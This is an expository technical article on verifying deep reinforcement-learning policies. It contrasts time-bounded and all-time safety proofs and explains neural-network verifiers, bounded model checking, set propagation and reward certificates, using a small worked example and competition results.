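# Time-bounded and time-unbounded verification of deep reinforcement-learning policies

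## What it means for a learned policy to be safe for all time

The verification of deep reinforcement-learning policies is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a system can and cannot do. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The learning is "deep" when a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have trained such networks to balance a pole on a cart, to keep a car at a distance from the car ahead, and to dock a simulated spacecraft. Good training scores are evidence about the situations that came up in training, but verification aims for a proof about how the trained network behaves in every situation within a stated range.

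A time-bounded safety proof covers a fixed number of steps, while a time-unbounded proof covers every step the system will ever take. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) introduced what they describe as the first time-unbounded verification method for neural networks that control dynamical systems. They say earlier methods covered only finite time.

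### The closed loop

At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the environment is in a state x(t), a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The agent receives an observation of that state, which may omit part of it or carry sensor noise. The policy π is the function, here a neural network, that maps the observation to an action. The environment then moves to its next state according to an update function f, and a disturbance w(t), such as a gust of wind, shifts the result. The agent does not control the disturbance, but it lies in a known set W. If the agent observes the whole state exactly, one step is

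x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) + w(t), with w(t) in W.

With imperfect sensors, π acts on an observation y(t) = g(x(t)) + d(t) instead of the state x(t), where g selects what the sensors measure and d(t) is a second disturbance. The policy and environment together form the closed loop, since each one's output is the other's input at every step. Each combination of an allowed starting state and a sequence of disturbances produces a trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2), ….

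Let X₀ be the set of starting states and B the set of bad states, those the system must never enter. The two safety claims differ only in their last few words:

- Time-bounded safety: for every x(0) in X₀ and every sequence of disturbances in W, x(t) is outside B for t = 0, 1, …, T.
- Time-unbounded safety: for every x(0) in X₀ and every sequence of disturbances in W, x(t) is outside B for every t ≥ 0.

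The number T is the horizon. Neither claim involves probability. Bacci and colleagues train their agents with probability distributions over starting states and disturbances, then verify them against only the sets of possible values, so an unlikely disturbance counts as much as a common one. The claims don't cover performance either. In the cruise-control example, the bad states are those in which the rear car has reached or passed the front one. An agent that always brakes is therefore trivially safe, and the interesting policies are those that also perform their task.

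### A running example

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show most of what follows. Its policy is a very small neural network,

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, the most common building block of the networks that verifiers handle. For positive x the first term gives −x and the second gives 0. For negative x the first gives 0 and the second gives −x. So u = −x throughout: the policy pushes the state back towards zero. The environment, or "plant" in the language of control engineering, is

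x' = x + 0.5u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.2,

where x' is the next state. The system starts with |x| ≤ 0.4, and the bad states are those with |x| ≥ 2.

If x(0) = 0.4 and the disturbance is −0.2 at every step, the policy gives u = −0.4, so x(1) = 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The next action is u = 0, which gives x(2) = −0.2, and then u = 0.2 gives x(3) = −0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3. If the disturbance is +0.2 instead, the state stays at 0.4, since 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

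Those are two trajectories out of infinitely many. To cover the rest one has to compute with sets. The closed loop simplifies to x' = 0.5x + w, so one step halves the interval [−0.4, 0.4] to [−0.2, 0.2] and the disturbance widens it back to [−0.4, 0.4]. The second step gives the same interval, and so does the third. This interval is the reachable set, the set of all states that the closed loop can enter from the allowed starts. (It is also an inductive invariant, a set that contains the starting states and that no single step can leave, and most all-time proofs rest on finding one.)

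For a network of realistic size, computing the exact reachable set usually takes too much computation, so verifiers use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the over-approximation avoids the bad states, so does the reachable set. If it includes a bad state, the result is inconclusive, because that state may be unreachable. Suppose a verifier bounds x and u separately, ignoring that u depends on x. From |x| ≤ 0.4 it derives |u| ≤ 0.4, and hence |x'| ≤ 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. The next two steps give bounds of 1.4 and 2.3, and 2.3 is in the bad region. Reaching 2.3 requires combining x = 1.4 with u = +1.4, but the policy outputs −1.4 at x = 1.4, so the counterexample is spurious. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) defines a spurious counterexample for networks alone, as an input that violates the property on the over-approximating network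 and satisfies it on the original. In a closed loop, whole trajectories can be spurious in the same way.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of the field, defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds", and as complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is a real violation. The crude calculation above is sound because it can never pass an unsafe system, but it is incomplete because it fails to clear a safe one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

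### What a finite run can settle

With the policy switched off, u = 0 and x' = x + w. Starting from 0.4 with a disturbance of +0.2 at every step, the state reaches 2.0 at step 8. The system is therefore unsafe, whatever it does afterwards. A check with T = 7 would still pass it, as it would the controlled system, because no uncontrolled trajectory gets beyond 1.8 by then.

This asymmetry applies to safety properties in general. Observing a run can refute all-time safety but never confirm it. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, informally describe a safety property as a requirement that some "bad thing" does not happen during execution. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, examine what an observer of a running system can conclude about such a requirement. Once the bad state appears, the violation is irrevocable and observation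 can stop. Until then, the run always has one conceivable continuation that avoids the bad state and another that enters it, so the three-valued logic they study returns neither true nor false.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of a friendly competition among verifiers for closed loops with neural-network controllers. One entrant, CORA, begins most benchmarks by simulating random runs to look for a violation. If it finds one, it re-checks that run with set-based analysis, because simulations are not sound. It attempts a proof only if it finds no violation.

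A policy is safe for all time if it is safe up to every time bound T, but proving safety for finitely many bounds does not prove it for the rest. A proof must therefore rely on how f and π behave in a single step. The proof for the running example took one line of arithmetic, but no algorithm can find such a proof for every safe system.

### Episodes end before deployment does

In reinforcement learning, the gap between T steps and all steps has a second meaning, because training is also bounded. An agent learns in episodes, each from a fresh starting state, and someone has to decide when an episode stops. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, distinguishes two kinds of ending. Termination is part of the task, such as a robot's fall. Truncation is imposed from outside, typically because a task without an end would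 otherwise hold up training forever. For example, the goal of the pole-balancing task is to keep the pole upright for as long as possible, but the current version cuts the episode at 500 steps, according to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*. Bacci and colleagues allowed 8,000 steps for their version of the task and 1,000 for cruise control.

A policy can do very well up to the time limit and badly after it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a two-state game in which the optimal policy does this. The agent can stay in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1, but B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every later step. In an episode of T steps, the best plan is to wait for T − 1 steps and jump at the last. The same behaviour appeared in a simulated one-legged hopping robot with a 300-step limit and the remaining time as one of its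 inputs. The robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, a "photo finish" that gains distance but would end in a fall if the simulation continued.

Those agents had a clock, but a policy without one can also fail, because a long run may take it to states it never visited in training. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, removed resets from several standard tasks. In one of them, a swimming robot, the angle of the front segment drifted from 0 to about −50 radians over the first million steps, so the agent kept encountering new values. When they wrapped the angle at each full turn, which leaves the physics unchanged, three of the four algorithms improved severalfold. The experiment measured learning, not safety, but it shows how much resets help to keep an agent near its starting states, and a deployed system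 may have no resets.

There is evidence on the other side as well. Pardo and colleagues changed the learning rule so that, when the cap cut an episode short, the algorithm still counted an estimate of the reward that lay beyond. After training on episodes of a few hundred steps, the hopper kept hopping for at least a million, about two hours of simulated time. So policies can generalise past their episodes. Direct measurements of how often they do are thin. *Tape* (2026), a benchmark built on cellular automata, reports seven agents that trained at a horizon of 32 steps and then ran at 64. Their success rates dropped slightly, but none had reached even 10 per cent to begin with, and little follows from that. (The phrase "horizon generalisation" does appear in the literature with another sense: in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) it means success at distant goals after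 training on nearby ones.)

A time-unbounded proof establishes that one policy is safe for all time in one model of its environment. Bacci and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to test whether a policy generalises, as well as a way to verify its safety. With the simpler of their two cruise-control rewards, they attempted a proof only once the agent averaged the full 1,000 points in 1,000-step episodes, meaning that it had not crashed in any of the test runs. Safety beyond step 1,000 is an extrapolation from those runs until it is proved. A failed proof attempt does not necessarily mean that the policy has failed to generalise, because the over-approximation may be too loose.

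### When a bounded claim is enough

If a task ends within the verification horizon, time-bounded safety is enough. All twelve benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe have fixed time windows, and in some the window covers the whole task. In one, a robot has to avoid an obstacle for six seconds and be in the goal region at the six-second mark, which completes the task.

In other benchmarks, the verified period ends before the task does. The aircraft benchmark starts 25 seconds before two planes lose their horizontal separation and covers only the first ten one-second steps. The docking benchmark requires a spacecraft to respect a speed limit for 40 seconds. The craft starts at least 99 metres from its target, and the limit at the allowed starting distances is between 0.4 and about 0.5 metres per second. A craft that obeys the limit travels at most about 20 metres in that time, so the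 proof covers only the start of the approach.

Some tasks have no natural end. Wan and colleagues give inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as everyday problems that nobody can reset. Cruise control and pole balancing should also stay safe indefinitely, but the cruise-control benchmark checks only the five seconds after the car in front brakes, and the cart-pole benchmark checks only that the pole is still between the eighth second and the tenth. These windows are short partly because of the tools. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) notes that the tools entered in this competition series use reachability analysis over a bounded horizon.

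Some tasks are certain to end, but only after many steps. The quadrotor benchmark updates its controls every 0.1 seconds and covers 50 steps, whereas a half-hour flight would take 18,000. At that length, an all-time proof may be easier to get than a bounded one. For tasks that repeat, such as aircraft encounters, a bounded proof about one encounter applies to the next only if the next also begins inside X₀.

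### Three kinds of claim

A safety claim about a single decision is weaker than both of these. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) observes that most verification methods address this "open-loop" problem, which leaves out the environment. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call it step-wise verification, and their overview table lists more than a dozen step-wise methods and three multi-step ones.

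| Claim | What must hold | What it involves | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | For every x in a chosen set, π(x) is an allowed action | The network alone | If x is between −0.4 and 0.4, so is u |
| T steps | x(t) is outside B for t = 0, …, T | The closed loop, up to the horizon | x stays strictly between −2 and 2 through step 3 |
| All time | x(t) is outside B for every t ≥ 0 | The closed loop, without a horizon | x stays strictly between −2 and 2 forever |

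Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every individual step and still become unsafe as small errors compound. The running example shows how little the first row constrains the other two. If the network stays the same but the plant responds more strongly, with x' = x + 2.5u + w, the one-decision claim remains true. But the closed loop becomes x' = −1.5x + w, and from x(0) = 0.4, disturbances of −0.2, +0.2 and −0.2 take the state to −0.8, then 1.4, then −2.3.

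## What neural-network verifiers prove about a single decision

A query to a neural-network verifier has three parts: a network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. By convention, Q describes the behaviour to rule out. The verifier looks for an input x that satisfies P and whose output N(x) satisfies Q. Such an input is a counterexample, and if the verifier proves that none exists, the property holds. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. To check that a network's output always exceeds 5, the user leaves the inputs unrestricted and sets Q to "the output is at most 5". In their network the input (0, −1) produces the output 0, so the property fails. (Solvers call a counterexample "SAT", for satisfiable, and a proof "UNSAT", so SAT is the bad news.)

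If N is a policy, its input is an observation and its output is an action or a score for each available action. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. P covers every sensor reading within a given error of the nominal one, and Q is the condition that "forward" gets the highest score. The query does not consider where the robot goes next.

Certifying adversarial robustness is a special case. Here P is a ball around one observation s, for instance all inputs in which no component differs from s by more than ε. Q is the condition that some action other than the one chosen at s scores at least as high as the chosen one. Proving that no input in P satisfies Q shows that no perturbation of size ε or less changes the decision. It does not show that the decision is good, because a policy that chooses the wrong action at s can pass the check by choosing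 that same action throughout P.

The policy of the running example, u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two hidden neurons, which is enough to show how verifiers work. Suppose the property is that the action cancels the state to within 0.1 whenever |x| ≤ 0.4. Write z₁ = x and z₂ = −x for the values that enter the two neurons, and h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂) for the values that leave them. The quantity to bound is

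y = x + u = x − h₁ + h₂.

The extra x reaches the output through a skip connection, which bypasses the hidden layer. (One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same device because the older query format could not relate outputs to inputs.) Changing the sign of x changes the sign of y, so proving y ≤ 0.1 is enough, and Q is y > 0.1. The true value of y is always 0, but a verifier has to establish this from the weights.

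### Exact search

A ReLU neuron is either on, with h = z, or off, with h = 0. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the whole network is linear, and exact methods search over these patterns. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) does it with one extra variable δ per neuron, which must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between L < 0 and U > 0, the neuron becomes four linear constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ Uδ, h ≤ z − L(1 − δ).

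With δ = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. With δ = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then gives z ≤ 0. This is called the "big-M" encoding because textbooks use M for a constant large enough to switch a constraint off. Here L and U are those constants, and tighter values make the search faster.

In the example L = −0.4 and U = 0.4 for both neurons, and there are four patterns:

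- δ₁ = 1, δ₂ = 0: x ≥ 0, h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = 0.
- δ₁ = 0, δ₂ = 1: x ≤ 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = 0.
- δ₁ = δ₂, both on or both off: x must be 0, so y = 0.

No pattern allows y > 0.1, so the property holds. A real solver avoids listing every pattern where it can. It first lets each δ take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The constraints on h become h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ 0.5z + 0.2. The largest possible y is then 0.2, at x = 0 with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.2. Since 0.2 exceeds 0.1, this doesn't prove the property, so the solver must go on to fix the δs to whole numbers.

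Marabou, which Marzari and colleagues list as sound and complete, comes from satisfiability solving. It first treats z and h as separate variables that need only satisfy the linear constraints. For example, it might begin with x = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.2, where y = 0.2 satisfies Q. But h₂ should be ReLU(0) = 0, and correcting it lowers y to 0, which violates Q. When repairs keep failing, the solver splits on a neuron. If z₁ ≥ 0, then z₂ ≤ 0, so h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and y = 0. If z₁ ≤ 0, y is also 0. Both branches contradict Q. NeuralSAT, a related tool, also records the combinations of choices that led to a contradiction to avoid exploring them again.

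For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a linear program can confirm a counterexample in polynomial time, given which neurons are on and which are off. It is NP-hard because ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of three-term clauses. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons. Another, y₂, is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x, which is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

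So unless P = NP, no verifier can settle every query in polynomial time. This limit concerns the worst case, though, and in the 2026 competition four tools solved all 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

### Bound propagation, then splitting

The other main method initially computes bounds instead of an exact answer. The crudest version propagates intervals through the network. If |x| ≤ 0.4, then h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.4, so y is at most 0.4 − 0 + 0.4 = 0.8. As in the crude closed-loop calculation earlier, the bound is loose because it ignores that all three terms depend on the same x.

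Linear bounds keep track of that dependence. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, computes them. If a neuron's input z can have either sign, two straight lines enclose its output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L), for any α between 0 and 1.

In the example the upper line is 0.5z + 0.2. An upper bound on y = x − h₁ + h₂ needs the lower line for h₁, which enters with a minus sign, and the upper line for h₂:

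y ≤ x − αx + (−0.5x + 0.2) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.2.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side reaches 0.4 in the interval. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.2, the same as the relaxed MILP gave. The "α" in the tool's name refers to this slope, which the tool tunes by gradient ascent.

In a deeper network, the calculation works backwards from the output. At each ReLU layer, it replaces every neuron with one of its two lines, chosen by the sign of the neuron's coefficient, and then substitutes the previous layer's weights. The result is a linear expression in the input alone. Its extreme value over a box lies at a corner, which the signs of the coefficients identify. A pass takes about as long as a backward gradient pass in training. The L and U of each hidden neuron come from running the same procedure with that neuron as the output.

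The bound of 0.2 still doesn't prove y ≤ 0.1. Branch and bound splits the problem into smaller ones, in this case by dividing the interval at x = 0. On [0, 0.4] the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so no approximation is needed and y = 0 exactly. The same happens on [−0.4, 0] with the neurons reversed. Both halves satisfy y ≤ 0.1, which completes the proof.

On larger problems, α,β-CROWN first runs a gradient-based attack to look for a counterexample, because finding one, if it exists, takes less computation than a proof. It then keeps a stack of boxes, bounds many at once on a graphics processor, discards those on which it can prove the property, and halves the rest. It may cut the longest side of a box, or the side where the coefficient of the linear bound times the width is largest. It can also split on neurons instead of inputs, adding the on or off condition as a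 constraint. If the time limit expires with boxes left on the stack, it returns "unknown".

Bound propagation produces an over-approximation R of the outputs the network can give on P. As with reachable sets, the property is proved if R avoids the unsafe set Y, and a partial overlap is inconclusive. If R lies entirely inside Y, every input in P is a counterexample. Marzari and colleagues formally define only the condition for a violation, R ⊆ Y, and state it as an "if and only if", which is too strict. For example, if actions above 0.3 are unsafe in the running example, the condition fails because the possible actions fill the interval from −0.4 to 0.4, but x = −0.4 still produces the unsafe action 0.4.

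One counterexample may not be enough for debugging, so some tools compute the whole set of inputs that lead to unsafe outputs. Computing this set exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Marzari and colleagues report a comparison on a collision-avoidance network in which the exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method, PREMAP, recovered 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds.

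### How large a network

Verifiers have improved considerably since 2021, when Amir and colleagues wrote that no tool could verify industrial networks with millions of parameters. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, which its developers built in about two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

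| Benchmark | Task of the network | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformer | Image classification | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 | Image classification | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

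Parameter count is a poor predictor of difficulty. The tools had no trouble with the largest network in the table and the most trouble with one of the smallest. This is partly because the designers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks removed the queries that simple bound propagation could already prove, and partly because of the choice of P, since some of the VGGNet queries perturb only a single pixel. Splitting probably accounts for much of the leading tools' advantage. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

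The ACAS Xu row is the most relevant to control policies, which often have few inputs and a few hundred neurons, because the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 neurons. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now resolve every query within a limit of 116 seconds per query. For policies of this size, the time needed to prove a property of a single decision is no longer the main obstacle. Policies that act on camera images are harder to verify.

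A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier's code. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. They can catch a false claim that a property holds only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the answer is known in advance. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT, which ranked tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had already removed queries with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

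### What the label "step-wise" describes

Marzari and colleagues classify methods as step-wise or multi-step, as formal or probabilistic, and by the strength of their guarantees. They also judge how readily each method applies to a trained policy. Their table lists nearly all the general-purpose verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV, as step-wise.

This describes the standard query correctly, but some of these tools do more. In their competition entry, NNV's developers say it can analyse neural-network control systems, which are closed loops. Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the next state of a closed loop by including the environment's update function in the network they pass to the verifier. Repeating the calculation covers several steps, and the same tool can check the one-step conditions of a certificate. The survey classes neural Lyapunov methods, which rely on such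 certificates, as multi-step. It also labels a method by Carr and colleagues step-wise, although its text cites that work for specifications over whole trajectories. The table's guarantee labels also need checking, since it lists nnenum as sound but not complete, while the tool's developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks.

Whether a result is time-bounded or time-unbounded therefore depends on the query, not the tool. The relevant parts of the query are the conditions P and Q and whether N contains only the policy or also the environment.

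### Robust decisions, unsafe runs

A policy that always accelerates gives the same output for every input, so its robustness query holds at every observation and for every ε, but a car under its control still hits the car in front. In the running example, the constant policy u = 1 is also robust but unsafe. The state rises by at least 0.3 per step under any disturbance, so every trajectory enters the bad region by step 8.

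A policy can meet a sensible specification at every decision and still crash. Suppose a policy must match the speed of the car ahead to within 0.1 metres per second, and a verifier proves that it does so for every possible observation. If the policy is always 0.1 metres per second too fast, every decision meets the specification, but a gap of 30 metres closes in 300 seconds.

The closed loop determines whether such errors accumulate. In the running example, an error of up to 0.1 in the action shifts the next state by up to 0.05. Each step also halves every earlier shift, so the total shift stays below 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + … = 0.1 forever. A query about the policy alone gives the same answer for this loop as for the earlier variant with the stronger plant, which amplifies errors.

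### Certificates for an episode's reward

A separate line of work certifies reinforcement-learning policies against an adversary who perturbs their observations but not the true state. Early methods certify one decision at a time. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes one such method, CARRL, as guaranteeing only that the network's estimate of future reward is stable at each step.

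Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify both single actions and total reward. They smooth the policy by averaging its action values over observations with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let q₁ and q₂ be the smoothed values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The action cannot change under any perturbation of length up to

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

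where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, r is about 0.026. This radius covers one decision. In a deterministic environment, though, a perturbation smaller than the smallest radius along a run of H steps changes none of its actions, so the reward for those H steps is unchanged too. For larger perturbations, the method searches the tree of all the action sequences that the adversary could cause and takes the lowest reward.

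Their other reward bounds treat the whole run as a single noisy input. Perturbations of length ε at each of H steps have a total length of ε√H, because the squared lengths add. The p-th percentile of reward under attack is therefore at least the p′-th percentile without attack, where p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ). For the median (p = 50 per cent) and ε/σ = 0.1, p′ is 16 per cent at 100 steps, 2.3 per cent at 400 steps, and about three in ten million at 2,500 steps. The bound weakens with every step and gives no guarantee for runs of unlimited length.

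Kumar and colleagues allow a stronger adversary, who watches the run and adapts, but has one budget B for the whole episode. They prove that the worst case is no worse than spending all of B on the first observation. If the noisy policy reaches a given reward with probability p without interference, it does so with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) under attack. For p = 0.95 and B = σ, that is 0.74. The formula does not include the number of steps, but the guarantee covers smaller errors per step in longer episodes. Spread evenly over T steps, the budget allows only B/√T per step, so a sensor error of constant size eventually exceeds it. The bounds can still be useful for short tasks. In Pong and cart-pole, the average reward certified against any attack within the budget was higher than the reward undefended agents achieved under one practical attack.

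*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends these bounds on an episode's mean reward to other measures of perturbation size, including changes to the actions themselves. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) replaces the mean with a measure that penalises variable outcomes, again over a finite horizon. In its experiments, training with some risk aversion raised the certified bound, but too much lowered it.

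These reward certificates differ from a safety proof in more than their horizon. Those based on smoothing apply to the smoothed policy, not the original network, and they usually rest on sampled runs, so they hold with high confidence rather than certainty. A high average reward also doesn't rule out an occasional crash. Kumar and colleagues note that a long finite game approximates an endless one if rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. For safety, the problem with this approximation is that it gives late failures little weight. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 1,000 reduces the total reward by about 0.00004 times as much as the same crash at the start.

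## Checking a fixed number of steps

To guarantee a policy's behavior for T steps, a verifier has to track how each action changes the environment and the next observation. Verifiers do this in two ways. Bounded model checking encodes an entire run in a single query and searches for a run that reaches a bad state. Set propagation moves forward one step at a time, keeping a set that contains every state the system could be in. Both reuse the methods for single decisions, and both get harder as the horizon grows, because the single query becomes too large to search and the sets tend to include too many unreachable states to prove anything.

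### One query for the whole run

In bounded model checking with horizon k, the unknowns are the states x(0), …, x(k) and the disturbances w(0), …, w(k−1). The solver looks for values that satisfy three conditions:

- x(0) is in X₀;
- x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) + w(t), with w(t) in W, for t = 0, …, k − 1;
- x(t) is in B for at least one t from 0 to k.

A solution is a run that enters a bad state. If none exists, the system is safe for k steps. The policy π appears k times in the second condition, so the solver has to work with k copies of the network, linked by the environment's update function.

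Checking three steps of the running example requires three copies of the network with two ReLUs each, so the six neurons have 2⁶ = 64 on/off patterns. Unless some state is exactly 0, exactly one neuron in each copy is on, which leaves eight possible patterns. In all eight, u = −x at every step, so x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t) and x(3) is at most 0.4. The query therefore has no solution, and the system is safe for three steps.

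With n ReLUs per step, k steps have up to 2^(kn) activation patterns, while the number of variables grows only linearly with k.

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) built a tool of this kind, whiRL, on top of the Marabou verifier. One of their test cases was Aurora, a policy that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They retrained it with ReLUs because Marabou did not support its original activation functions. Aurora has 48 neurons and 30 inputs, which are the last ten values of each of three traffic measurements. At each step, a new value of each measurement replaces the oldest one, so most of the next input is already known. The query leaves the new values largely unconstrained, which over-approximates what a real connection could do.

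One requirement was that Aurora should not hold or raise its sending rate forever while it keeps losing packets. A violation is a loop in which the system returns to an earlier state without lowering the rate, since it could repeat that loop indefinitely. The search for loops among k successive states found no violation up to k = 8, where the query contained 384 neurons and up to 2³⁸⁴ patterns. It took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for 4 to 6, and hours for 7 and 8, and it reached the 24-hour limit from k = 9.

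Violations were much easier to find. On a link in excellent condition, Aurora should eventually raise its rate, but with k = 2 whiRL found within seconds that the policy could lower its rate to the minimum and keep it there. For Pensieve, a policy that picks the resolution of streamed video, queries took from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8. One counterexample at k = 8 is a 36-second video in which Pensieve picks the lowest resolution for every piece after the first, although the pieces download quickly.

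### How the cost grows with the horizon

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) reports how verification time grows with the number of steps for a policy with memory. The policy lands a simulated spacecraft in wind. It has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, so its action depends on earlier observations as well as the current one. Each query is whether the craft's tilt is below a given angle at step t. The table gives the time to settle the query for the tightest angle, 6 degrees, with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

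| Step | RNSVerify | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 6 | timed out | 93 s | 73 s |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392 s | 396 s |

RNSVerify, the oldest of the three, unrolls the recurrent network into a feedforward one that grows with every step. The recursive encoding instead defines each step's variables in terms of the previous step's. The newest method first propagates bounds through the steps, which is sometimes enough to settle the query. If it isn't, the solver can use the bounds to rule out either the on or the off state for some neurons, so it has fewer cases to search.

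Hosseini and colleagues report a speedup of around an order of magnitude over the plain recursive encoding for the longer horizons. At step 10, the speedup is about fourfold. The newest method's running time still rises by about half with each step between steps 4 and 10. If that continued, step 20 would take around seven hours and step 50 more than a century. This is a rough extrapolation from one policy, but it shows why faster solvers extend the horizon by only a few steps.

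Each query also covers the tilt at only one step, so a safety claim about all of the first ten steps needs all ten queries, which together took 18 minutes. The MILP search is exact, but it uses a model that replaces the trigonometric functions in the lander's equations of motion with piecewise-linear approximations.

### One set for each step

Set propagation avoids the growing query. It starts with R(0) = X₀ and repeatedly computes a set R(t+1) that contains f(x, π(x)) + w for every x in R(t) and every w in W. If none of the sets up to R(T) contains a bad state, the system is safe for T steps. If each step takes about the same time, the total time is roughly proportional to T.

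Competition tools such as NNV, CORA, JuliaReach, POLAR, Verisig and CROWN-Reach work this way but differ in how they represent the sets and pass them through the network. Verisig, for example, uses the fact that the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, solves a simple differential equation. It rewrites the network as a system of such equations, which an existing tool for physical systems can process along with the plant.

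The difficulty is keeping the computed sets precise. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) describe this problem in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* for the case where one tool bounds the network's output and another takes this range as the input to the plant. Each tool may compute tight bounds on its own part, but the combined sets become loose after a few control steps.

The crude calculation for the running example, which ignored the link between x and u, shows why. If r is the bound on |x| before a step, the bound after it is

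r + 0.5r + 0.2 = 1.5r + 0.2.

This rule produced the bounds of 0.8, 1.4 and 2.3, which enter the bad states at step 3 although the true system never leaves |x| ≤ 0.4. The policy's correction reduces the coefficient of x from 1 to 0.5 in the true system, but the crude analysis raises the coefficient to 1.5 because it allows for a policy that pushes in the wrong direction.

After t steps the bound is 0.8 × 1.5^t − 0.4. Because each step multiplies earlier errors by 1.5, a larger safety margin helps very little. If the bad states began at |x| = 100 instead of 2, the bound would reach them at step 12, only nine steps later. The factor per step matters more than the size of any single error, because with a factor below 1 the effect of early errors would fade and the bound would level off.

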